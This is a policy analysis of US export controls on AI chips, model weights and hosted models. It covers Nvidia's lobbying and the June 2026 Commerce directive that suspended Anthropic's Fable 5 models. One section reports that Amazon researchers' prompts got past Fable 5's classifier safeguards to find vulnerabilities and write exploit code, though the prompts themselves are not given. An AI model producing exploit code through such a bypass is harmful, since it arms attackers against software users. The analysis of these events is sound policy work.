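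CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* later reported a more serious allegation from insiders, that Lutnick and his deputies had held up smuggling investigations and that Commerce Department investigators had turned to the FBI. CBS News also reported that Lutnick would testify about Nvidia on December 17. The insiders' claims are unproven, but they may help explain why the White House had other departments write the rule. The change made good relations with the Commerce Department much less useful to companies.

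### The text of December 8

House Republicans published a new text of the defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on December 8. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, describes two provisions on chips:

- Total shipments of the chips concerned to China and Macau may not exceed half of total shipments of those chips to customers for use in the United States.
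- The Commerce Department must refuse every license to export the most advanced chips to companies located or registered in countries of concern, which include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and North Korea.

The first provision closely follows a condition in the BIS rule of January 2026, and putting it into law would keep BIS from dropping it. If all 879,000 chips that the administration had approved by May had been of one type, their makers would have had to ship at least 1.76 million of that type to American customers.

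The provision also implies that some sales to China will continue, most likely of the H200, since a limit of half would be pointless if the law banned all sales. Together, the two provisions would let Nvidia keep its permission to sell older chips, on stricter terms, but rule out the weakened Blackwell that Trump had once said he was open to allowing. Nvidia could tolerate that for a while because its revenue had kept growing without China.

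It is unclear whether Nvidia and AMD won this partial reprieve. They had asked for softer provisions, and a bill that allows some sales is softer than one that allows none. But the administration had its own reason to protect a policy it had adopted a year earlier. Comparing the July and December texts line by line, as Haeder and Yackee did with federal rules, would provide better evidence.

RIA Novosti's article does not mention chip tracking, rented computing or chipmaking equipment, so it does not show what happened to the other three bills. The defense bill published on December 8 had no number, and both chambers still had to vote on it before it could go to the president. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than 50 years, so any chip provisions that stay in the text will very likely become law.

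### Nvidia's general counsel and the trade association

People other than Huang did much of Nvidia's lobbying. On December 1, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, had helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. The effort aimed to persuade federal lawmakers to let the industry keep selling to China. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

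Huang testified the same day that Teter was responsible for dealing with the government, export compliance and checks on customers. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026) reports that Teter also oversaw Nvidia's government affairs team. Combining these jobs has a drawback, because the executive who asks officials for permission to sell more chips must also tell the company which customers to refuse.

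The $10.5 million figure is harder to confirm because official disclosures do not break spending down by issue. The association also lobbies on research funding and supply chains, so even a matching total would not show how much it spent on China. For comparison, Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1.

Both sums are small compared with the sales at stake. In early 2025, Nvidia's H20 sales brought in $10.5 million about every four hours. The association offered the appearance of speaking for a whole industry, which money alone could not buy. A large member that helps direct the lobbying also has some say over which shared requests get the most effort.

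Personal contact helps a company like Nvidia because it is fast and leaves few public records. In 2025 it let Huang bargain directly with the president over the government's share of H20 revenue. But it ties the company's case to the reputations of a few people, while a written comment on a rule does not lose value when its author resigns. AMD had asked for the same changes to the defense bill and had no part in the scandal, but it would face the same restrictions.

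Huang kept his access to the president, and Trump called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" when he returned. But the president could not by himself keep a provision out of a bill that leaders in both chambers wanted. Nvidia had focused its lobbying on the White House and the Commerce Department because they decide on licenses, and this worked while Congress left those decisions to them.

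## Controls on model weights and hosted models, 2024 to 2026

The remote access rule of November 2026 covers foreigners who use American chips over the internet. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls to foreigners who used two American AI models over the internet. Until then, officials had treated such use as outside the export rules.

### Three ways to share a model

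Suppose a bank in Brussels wants to use an American AI model to check its software for flaws. The developer can send the bank the model's weights. The bank can then run the model on its own computers indefinitely or retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and a thief could steal the weights from the bank. The developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download. Or it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell the bank hosted access, which lets the bank send questions over the internet and get answers. The developer can then watch for misuse and cut the bank off within hours.

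| What the developer does | What the foreign user gets | American treatment before June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends weights to a chosen recipient | A complete copy | License needed for the most advanced closed models under a 2025 rule that officials do not enforce |
| Publishes weights | A complete copy, which everyone else can have too | No license needed |
| Sells hosted access | Answers | Not an export |

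The last row is based on three advisory opinions that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). BIS reasoned that a foreigner who uses software on an American company's servers receives a service, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The second row follows from a general exemption for published technology and software.

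Publishing a model's weights gives a hostile government the most access to the model and hosting it gives the least, so the exemption for published weights is hard to justify by risk alone. Officials have justified it on other grounds, since nobody can enforce a license requirement on a file that anyone can copy, and requiring permission to publish risks a lawsuit over free speech.

### The ENFORCE Act and open weights in 2024

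In May 2024 two Republicans and two Democrats in the House, including Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the ENFORCE Act. The bill would have given the Commerce Department explicit power to control exports of AI systems that endanger national security, and to stop Americans from helping foreigners develop such systems. It would also have removed some of the legal obstacles to controlling open-weight models. The committee approved it 43 to 3 that month, but the full House never voted on it.

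Companies that publish weights were already making their case to another part of the Commerce Department, which was studying open-weight models on President Biden's orders. The largest was Meta, which publishes the Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in July 2024 that closing American models would not keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive and Chinese spies are good at stealing. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because theft can fail, while publishing a model makes it available to everyone. The risk of theft is also at least as good a reason to improve security as to publish the weights.

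The department's study, published that same month, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Meta and other publishers wanted this outcome, but academic researchers and smaller developers had also asked for it, so the recommendation is weak evidence of any one company's influence.

Officials in Washington got a second warning from California, where the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic misuse. Many in the open-source community feared they would be liable for what strangers did with their models, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites the backlash to explain why the Biden administration left open-weight models out of its own rule a few months later.

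### The weight control of January 2025

Besides limiting chip exports, the diffusion rule added entry 4E091 to the BIS control list. The entry required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so one chip would need roughly 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Fifty thousand H100s, the rule's cap for a middle-group country, would need 23 days at full speed, or about two months at 40 percent of full speed, which is closer to what real training runs achieve. The chip caps therefore could not have kept a middle-group country from training a model of this size, though they would have limited how often it could do so.

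Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that a foreign direct product rule also extended the control abroad. If an Indian company trained a large closed model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips, it could need an American license to send the weights to Singapore. A license exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo.

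*The Open Weight Paradox* reports that BIS exempted all published weights because it judged that their economic and social benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. This amounted to an automatic foreign availability test, because each time Meta or a Chinese developer published a stronger model, more closed models would fall outside the control without a petition or a BIS assessment.

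The best-known company objections to the diffusion rule came from Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft and were about chips. American developers had less reason to fight the rule's control on model weights. It exempted published weights, and a license exception let developers place unpublished weights in data centers in most of the world. The control also did not cover hosted services, because customers never received the weights.

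When BIS told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce the diffusion rule, it shelved the weight control along with the chip caps. There is no sign that any company lobbied specifically against the weight control, and BIS probably dropped it because it was part of an unpopular rule.

### June 12, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company let a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and government agencies use the model for defense through a program called Project Glasswing (HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026)). On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no mandatory licensing.

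A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received its approval (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

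Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' findings, reportedly through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

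At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Lutnick. It required a license to export the Mythos and Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement applied to many of Anthropic's own engineers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges.

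Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It warned that the same standard, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

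The administration described the events differently. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon. Rozenshtein (2026) presents both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and calls the facts murky.

Anthropic later supported its version by giving the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. This was a stronger foreign availability argument than the computer makers had in 1998, because a Chinese developer needs no American permission to offer its model. However, it covers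 only the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that the same bypass would unlock more dangerous abilities in Fable 5 that Kimi did not have, and testing Kimi could not rule that out. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of attacks.

In February the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that this led some people to suspect that the government was singling Anthropic out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fed the suspicion by celebrating the order. But officials withdrew the control within weeks of a technical fix and also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, which is evidence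 against the suspicion.

### How access returned

Anthropic complied immediately and argued in public, but it did not sue. It was already fighting the Defense Department in court, had confidentially filed to go public, and needed the Commerce Department's consent to bring back its best products. Its engineers met officials almost daily.

Others lobbied on its behalf. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Many signers used these models to find flaws in their own products. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether open-weight models had the same capabilities, and whether the department had followed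 the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies.

Allied governments complained more about their dependence on the United States than about the model. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier AI critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, proposed ways to increase Europe's digital autonomy. At the G7 summit in Evian that week, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models, though few details emerged (Grenada Chronicle). A European Commission spokesman said any solution should not discriminate against partners.

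On June 13 the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download the model and run it anywhere (Lawfare). Z.ai must have prepared the release before the order, so the release is not evidence that the order prompted Chinese companies to publish weights. But the order gave Z.ai a sales argument, much as American export limits had helped Brokat sell encryption software to German banks.

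On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward a "repeatable process" for future releases.

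Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work with government testers and a large allocation of computing power.

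Anthropic got its products back, and the government got cooperation that the executive order had made voluntary. Lutnick named these commitments in his letter, which suggests that they mattered. The published texts do not show how much the complaints from allies, customers and Congress contributed, because those complaints all arrived in the same two weeks. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may work better for companies than litigation. Cooperation was quicker for Anthropic, but it left the government's claim of authority untested.

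Amazon's role is the least clear. Its report set off the episode, but nobody has shown that Amazon wanted an export control, and it stood to lose money if Anthropic's sales fell. When a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about Jassy's reported warning, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global (2026)). Whether or not the warning influenced the decision, BIS depended on a company to find the problem, as it has for most technical facts since the 1990s.

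### Whether hosted access is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. One, in the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever been used to require a license for every foreigner. The requirement covered ordinary users, such as a nurse in Toronto asking Fable 5 about a drug interaction, although its stated purpose was to stop foreign military spies.

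The letter is lawful only if the model, or something users receive from it, is a controlled item and giving a user access counts as exporting that item. The weights are the simplest candidate, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would apply only to the foreign employees who handle them.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the second requirement for a deemed export, that the company "release" controlled technology to a foreigner. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that a theoretical chance to access technology is not a release. Fable users see the model's answers but never its weights, design or source code.

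The government's most promising counterargument rests on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models this way. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model from its answers, selling answers starts to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the compiled form of a program. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

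That comparison is probably too generous to Anthropic, since distillation is a routine way to build models, while reconstructing source code is slow and unreliable. But the distillation argument justifies less than Lutnick ordered. It would support limits on customers who send millions of queries, not on a lawyer in Montreal who sends ten a day.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that particular answers are controlled technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a foreign user asked for instructions to build a controlled hacking tool and Fable 5 supplied them, the answer might need a license, just as a researcher's email explaining an attack might have under the 2015 proposal on intrusion software. This theory fits the government's actual worry much better than a control on access does. It would also require officials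 to say which answers are dangerous, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. Some of what Amazon's researchers obtained may fall under the exemption that BIS adopted in 2021 for sharing information to fix software flaws.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) sets out the case for the government, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a model with military uses is exactly what they are meant to govern. This is a good argument that Congress could control hosted models, but it does not show that Congress has done so. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export law to remote use of controlled items, which suggests that most of its members thought existing law did not cover such use.

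Controlling deemed exports raises practical as well as legal objections. Rozenshtein points out that the control could have kept foreign researchers at Anthropic from working on the safeguards that officials wanted fixed. A speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about technology policy, recalled that the Biden administration had exempted most of its controls on emerging technologies from the deemed export rule because of the likely effect on American business. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on June 26, two weeks into the repair work.

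Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It made several of these arguments and claimed, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company. No court has therefore decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

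### Whether weights are speech

Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has barred the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict trade in such materials, but the 2018 Act, which Lutnick used, contains no such limit. The First Amendment gives the companies stronger protection, and it matters more for published weights than for hosted access.

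*The Open Weight Paradox* claims that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech, and that requiring a license to publish it must therefore meet the strictest constitutional test. The encryption cases give code less protection than that. The Bernstein ruling, which was later vacated, covered only source code, and the Sixth Circuit allowed national security to outweigh the protection.

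Weights resemble object code more than source code because nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers directly, whereas a programmer can read Bernstein's Snuffle and learn how it works. Publishers can reply that researchers study weights with software, that people modify and discuss them, and that a text need not be easy to read to count as speech. A judge could reasonably accept either argument, and might well treat a model that writes essays differently from one that guides missiles.

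In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections. In speech cases, those protections usually mean clear standards, a short deadline for officials and prompt court review. If the June letter had stopped someone from publishing weights, it would have failed on all three counts, because it applied "until further notice", set no test for lifting the requirement, and rested on a law that exempts most export decisions from ordinary court review.

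### Proposals since June

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models and that, for now, the executive order was the framework. He said companies that ignored it knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit access to their models. That threat gives developers a strong reason to take part in the voluntary system, which has no published standard for them to meet. Kessler also confirmed that BIS had not sent the June letter to other departments for the review that license applications receive, and said no such review was required.

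Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic wants a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process that treats all frontier developers equally. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for such a power, with safeguards against political favoritism, days before the June letter. The request fits the company's safety arguments, though a known procedure would also protect it from another sudden shutdown. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for rating safeguard bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. If officials adopted the scale, the companies would have written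 the threshold for controls.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a technical control under the temporary listing procedure it used in 2020 for software that labels satellite images. Developers would then know in advance which capabilities need a license. That would remove much of the uncertainty but would not settle the dispute over whether hosted access is an export.

Companies that publish weights, or profit when others do, worried that they might face restrictions next. On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. The letter came four days after reports that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The signers conceded that open weights carry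 "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot recall released weights or trace altered copies. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure (Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026)).

Nvidia's first version of the letter had 25 signatories, and by August 2 there were 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to people who run downloaded models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on, so both gain from open weights without publishing their own best work. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). The letter also defended distillation as a common and often legitimate technique. Anthropic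 had less reason to endorse that, because it had accused Chinese developers of abusing distillation.

Opponents of open weights have a harder time turning their concern into an export rule. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if officials apply them at the right points, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A license requirement would have to apply before publication, when the free speech objection is strongest. It would also bind only developers within reach of American law, so Z.ai and Moonshot could go on publishing their models in China.

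## What the earlier controls imply for model weights

Companies have usually managed to weaken an export control when at least one of these conditions held:

- A foreign supplier offered an equivalent product without restriction, as Chinese etcher makers did by 2015.
- The controlled market was worth a lot to the sellers, as China was to Nvidia and ASML.
- Officials relied on companies for technical facts, as BIS did when it rewrote its chip measure with an advisory committee.
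- Other groups wanted the same change, as banks, cryptographers and civil liberties groups did over encryption.
- The controlled material was already public, as much encryption source code was by 2000.

Some of these conditions hold for model weights today. How much they matter depends on whether a rule covers sending weights abroad, publishing them or selling hosted access.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

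A company that claims foreign availability must show that the foreign product is good enough and available in sufficient quantity. SEMI's petition on etchers depended on how many machines Chinese companies made. Anyone can copy published weights without limit, so with models the argument is mostly about quality. Quantity matters again when a user needs chips to run the model. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had outrun its computing capacity. A company in Brazil with its own Nvidia chips could avoid that shortage once Moonshot published the weights.

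Several groups have measured the quality gap between closed and open-weight models by finding when a closed model first reached the score of a leading open-weight one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and work by the research group Epoch AI compare general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compare hacking ability.

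| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon, United States) | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, short tasks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4 months | UK AISI |
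| Hacking, long simulated attacks, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | Nearly 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6–7 months | Barry |

These figures compare models that the public can use. Developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so their lead is probably longer. Kimi led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, so European open-weight models, such as those from the French company Mistral, were further behind by that measure.

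UK AISI measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but the gap later narrowed. The institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reported that Kimi matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights.

On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese models. The committees warned that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Their main example was a Z.ai model that, according to an American developer, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to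 six, but the committees' stronger point is that a lag of that length offers little safety when anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars.

The committees also examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies use Chinese models even though they can buy any American model without a license. Their choices are better evidence of comparable quality than the 1999 count of foreign encryption products, which gave little information about what customers chose. But the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This shows that Chinese models are good enough for ordinary business at a low price, but not that they match American ones at finding software flaws.

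Foreign availability is therefore a strong argument against controlling American models more than about six months old, but a weak one against controlling the newest. A control on the newest weights would cause a delay of months, while the EUV control has caused a delay of years. The British institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, so the value of a control depends on how many flaws they can fix during the delay.

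### Money, expertise and allies

Nvidia and ASML lobbied over export controls on markets that brought them billions. American AI developers have much less to lose if they cannot send closed weights abroad, since most customers need only the model's output and never receive the weights. Publishing weights earns developers nothing directly, so most of the money they could lose comes from hosted access.

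Officials still need companies' help, but less than they did with computers or lithography machines. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the same department as BIS, tests models itself. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but lagged the American frontier. The center can test a published model without anyone's permission, but it needs the developer to provide access to an unreleased one, and the developer will usually know more about the model's weaknesses.

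The coalition for open weights is as broad as the one against encryption controls, but AI developers have reasons to want limits on one another. Krywko reports that OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape" shortly before the company joined the open-weights letter. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI had also told a House committee that DeepSeek copied its models, and the committee cited that testimony in a report against DeepSeek. Applied Materials and Lam had likewise asked Washington for limits on their foreign competitors.

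The condition about published material holds completely for existing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. No government can recall published models, so controls can affect only models not yet released.

### Why a limit on training compute would age

The 2025 control on weights, 4E091, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Earlier technical limits went out of date in two ways. Office computers became fast enough to exceed the MTOPS limit, so the rule began to cover harmless products. The encryption limit stayed at 40-bit keys while computers became better at breaking them, so the exports that officials allowed became nearly useless to customers.

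A limit on training compute can become too strict and too loose at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more developers will pass 10^26 operations with models that are by then ordinary, while better training methods will let others build dangerous models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years, a quarter of the limit, and its developer would not need a license.

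Distillation speeds this up. Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A competitor collects millions of its answers and trains a smaller model on them with 2 × 10^25 operations. The copy may come close to the original on many tasks, but its training used a fifth of the computing that would trigger the limit. Officials could add the original's operations to the copy's total, but they would need to know where the answers came from, and a competitor that used fake accounts would not disclose that.

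Distillation also complicates the foreign availability argument. The House report concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. In July, the White House science director said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for this purpose, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If these accusations are right, American hosted models helped create the foreign substitutes that American companies can now cite against controls. The same problem arose with computers in the 1990s, because many of those sold abroad were American.

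Distillation may not transfer every skill equally well. In a joint American and British test in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent at turning known browser flaws into working attacks, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder suggested that reliance on distillation might explain the difference. If so, the weakness did not last long, because the next Kimi model matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's simulated networks.

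An export limit based on what a model can do would become outdated more slowly than one based on how much computing was used to train it. Officials could require a license for models that complete a certain simulated attack, and update the attack as defenses improve. Developers would then lobby over which attacks count, how many attempts the model gets and whether its safeguards stay on during the test.

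### A license to send closed weights abroad

This rule would hurt cloud companies and developers that run closed models in foreign data centers, as well as foreign banks and governments that want their own copies. They would probably lobby through trade associations and written comments for a license exception covering allied countries, like the one large cloud companies got in 2025.

The closest earlier case to a control on model weights is the EUV license. In both cases, very few companies hold the item, no foreign supplier matches the best version, and a government can examine each transfer. But an EUV machine is too big to steal, and its owner depends on ASML's engineers to keep it running. A thief can copy weights in hours and needs no help from the developer afterwards. ASML also lost orders from SMIC, whereas a developer that serves foreign customers from American data centers would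 lose almost nothing if it could not export weights.

The rule would not cover foreign use of a model through its website, a gap that companies have no reason to point out. Just Security warns that a foreign user might get code for a missile guidance system this way without obtaining the weights. Requiring a license to send weights abroad would therefore protect developers from some competitors and thieves but would not stop customers from misusing the models.

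### A license to publish weights

Amazon and Meta could no longer give away their best models, and Nvidia and Microsoft would lose some chip sales and computing rentals from people running them. Researchers and small companies would lose models they could modify. These groups have already written open letters. If officials refused a license, a publisher could also sue on free speech grounds, as Bernstein did.

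Published encryption source code is the nearest precedent for published model weights, because anyone can copy either one. But a graduate student could write the encryption program Snuffle alone, while only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, so officials would have far fewer publishers to watch. Encryption also mostly protects its users, while a model that is good at hacking helps attackers as well as defenders. Both differences make requiring a license to publish weights easier to defend than the old encryption rules.

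Foreign competition weakens the case for controlling weights like Ergo's. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index and the Chinese model Kimi scored 337, so Chinese developers were already ahead among open-weight models. If officials required a license only for models stronger than the best one already published anywhere, Amazon could have released Ergo without one. Such a rule would restrict American publishers little today, but they would need a license to release anything stronger than the best Chinese model.

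That conflicts with what many members of Congress want. The House report recommended creating an American open-weight initiative and barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A publisher could tell these lawmakers that a license requirement would push customers back to Chinese models.

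### A license for hosted access

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would lose the most from this rule, along with the cloud companies that rent them computing power and their foreign customers. They would lobby as Nvidia did over the H20, through private meetings with senior officials, because a few officials could quickly restore a lot of revenue. Allied governments and security professionals would probably join them, as they did after the June 2026 directive.

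The 2015 intrusion software proposal is the best comparison for controls on model weights. Defenders and attackers use the same techniques, and in both cases the rule could restrict a company's own foreign engineers. A compromise could follow the final rule of 2021, which gave hospitals and banks in most countries easy access but required licenses for government buyers in countries of concern. However, the operator of a hosted model can watch for attacks and cut off an account, while a company that has sold a hacking tool usually cannot see what the customer does with it. Officials could therefore ask for monitoring and customer checks instead of licenses, and developers would have a better argument for that than Rapid7 had for exempting tools with its own safety features.

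A developer may therefore support one of these rules and fight another. Suppose a company never publishes its weights and earns $10 billion a year, $4 billion of it from foreigners who use its models over the internet. If it needs a license to send weights to Ireland, it can still serve its Irish customers from servers in Virginia. If competitors need a license to publish weights, it loses nothing and may face fewer free alternatives. If it needs a license to give foreigners hosted access, the whole $4 billion depends on officials' decisions.

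Such a company can sincerely call for strict controls on weights while opposing controls on hosted access, and it can have good safety reasons for both positions. Officials should notice that these positions also serve its business interest, and should trust its statements more when it supports a rule that would cost it money.

### Safeguards against capture

Scheduled reviews would help with aging limits. Under the 1998 law on computer exports, a higher limit could take effect only six months after the president justified it to Congress. Open models trail closed ones by about six months, so reviews of model limits would have to come every few months to be useful. An expiry date is a simpler safeguard. The 2020 control on satellite image software would have lapsed after a year if BIS had not renewed it, so officials had to decide whether they still needed it. Each deadline also gives lobbyists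 a date to prepare for, which favors companies that can afford to lobby all year.

Government technical staff would probably help most, because they can check companies' claims. In 1998 GAO found that officials had relied on a study that offered no evidence for its main claim about computers. CAISI and its British counterpart can now test the equivalent claim about models. They can still make mistakes, and the British institute said it had probably slightly underestimated open models because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them.

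Officials could publish a list of their meetings with companies, with dates and subjects but no trade secrets. American lobbying reports do not list Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago or Teter's calls to officials. With a public list, a competitor or a member of Congress could ask about a bargain before the rule came out, though the list would not prevent the bargain.

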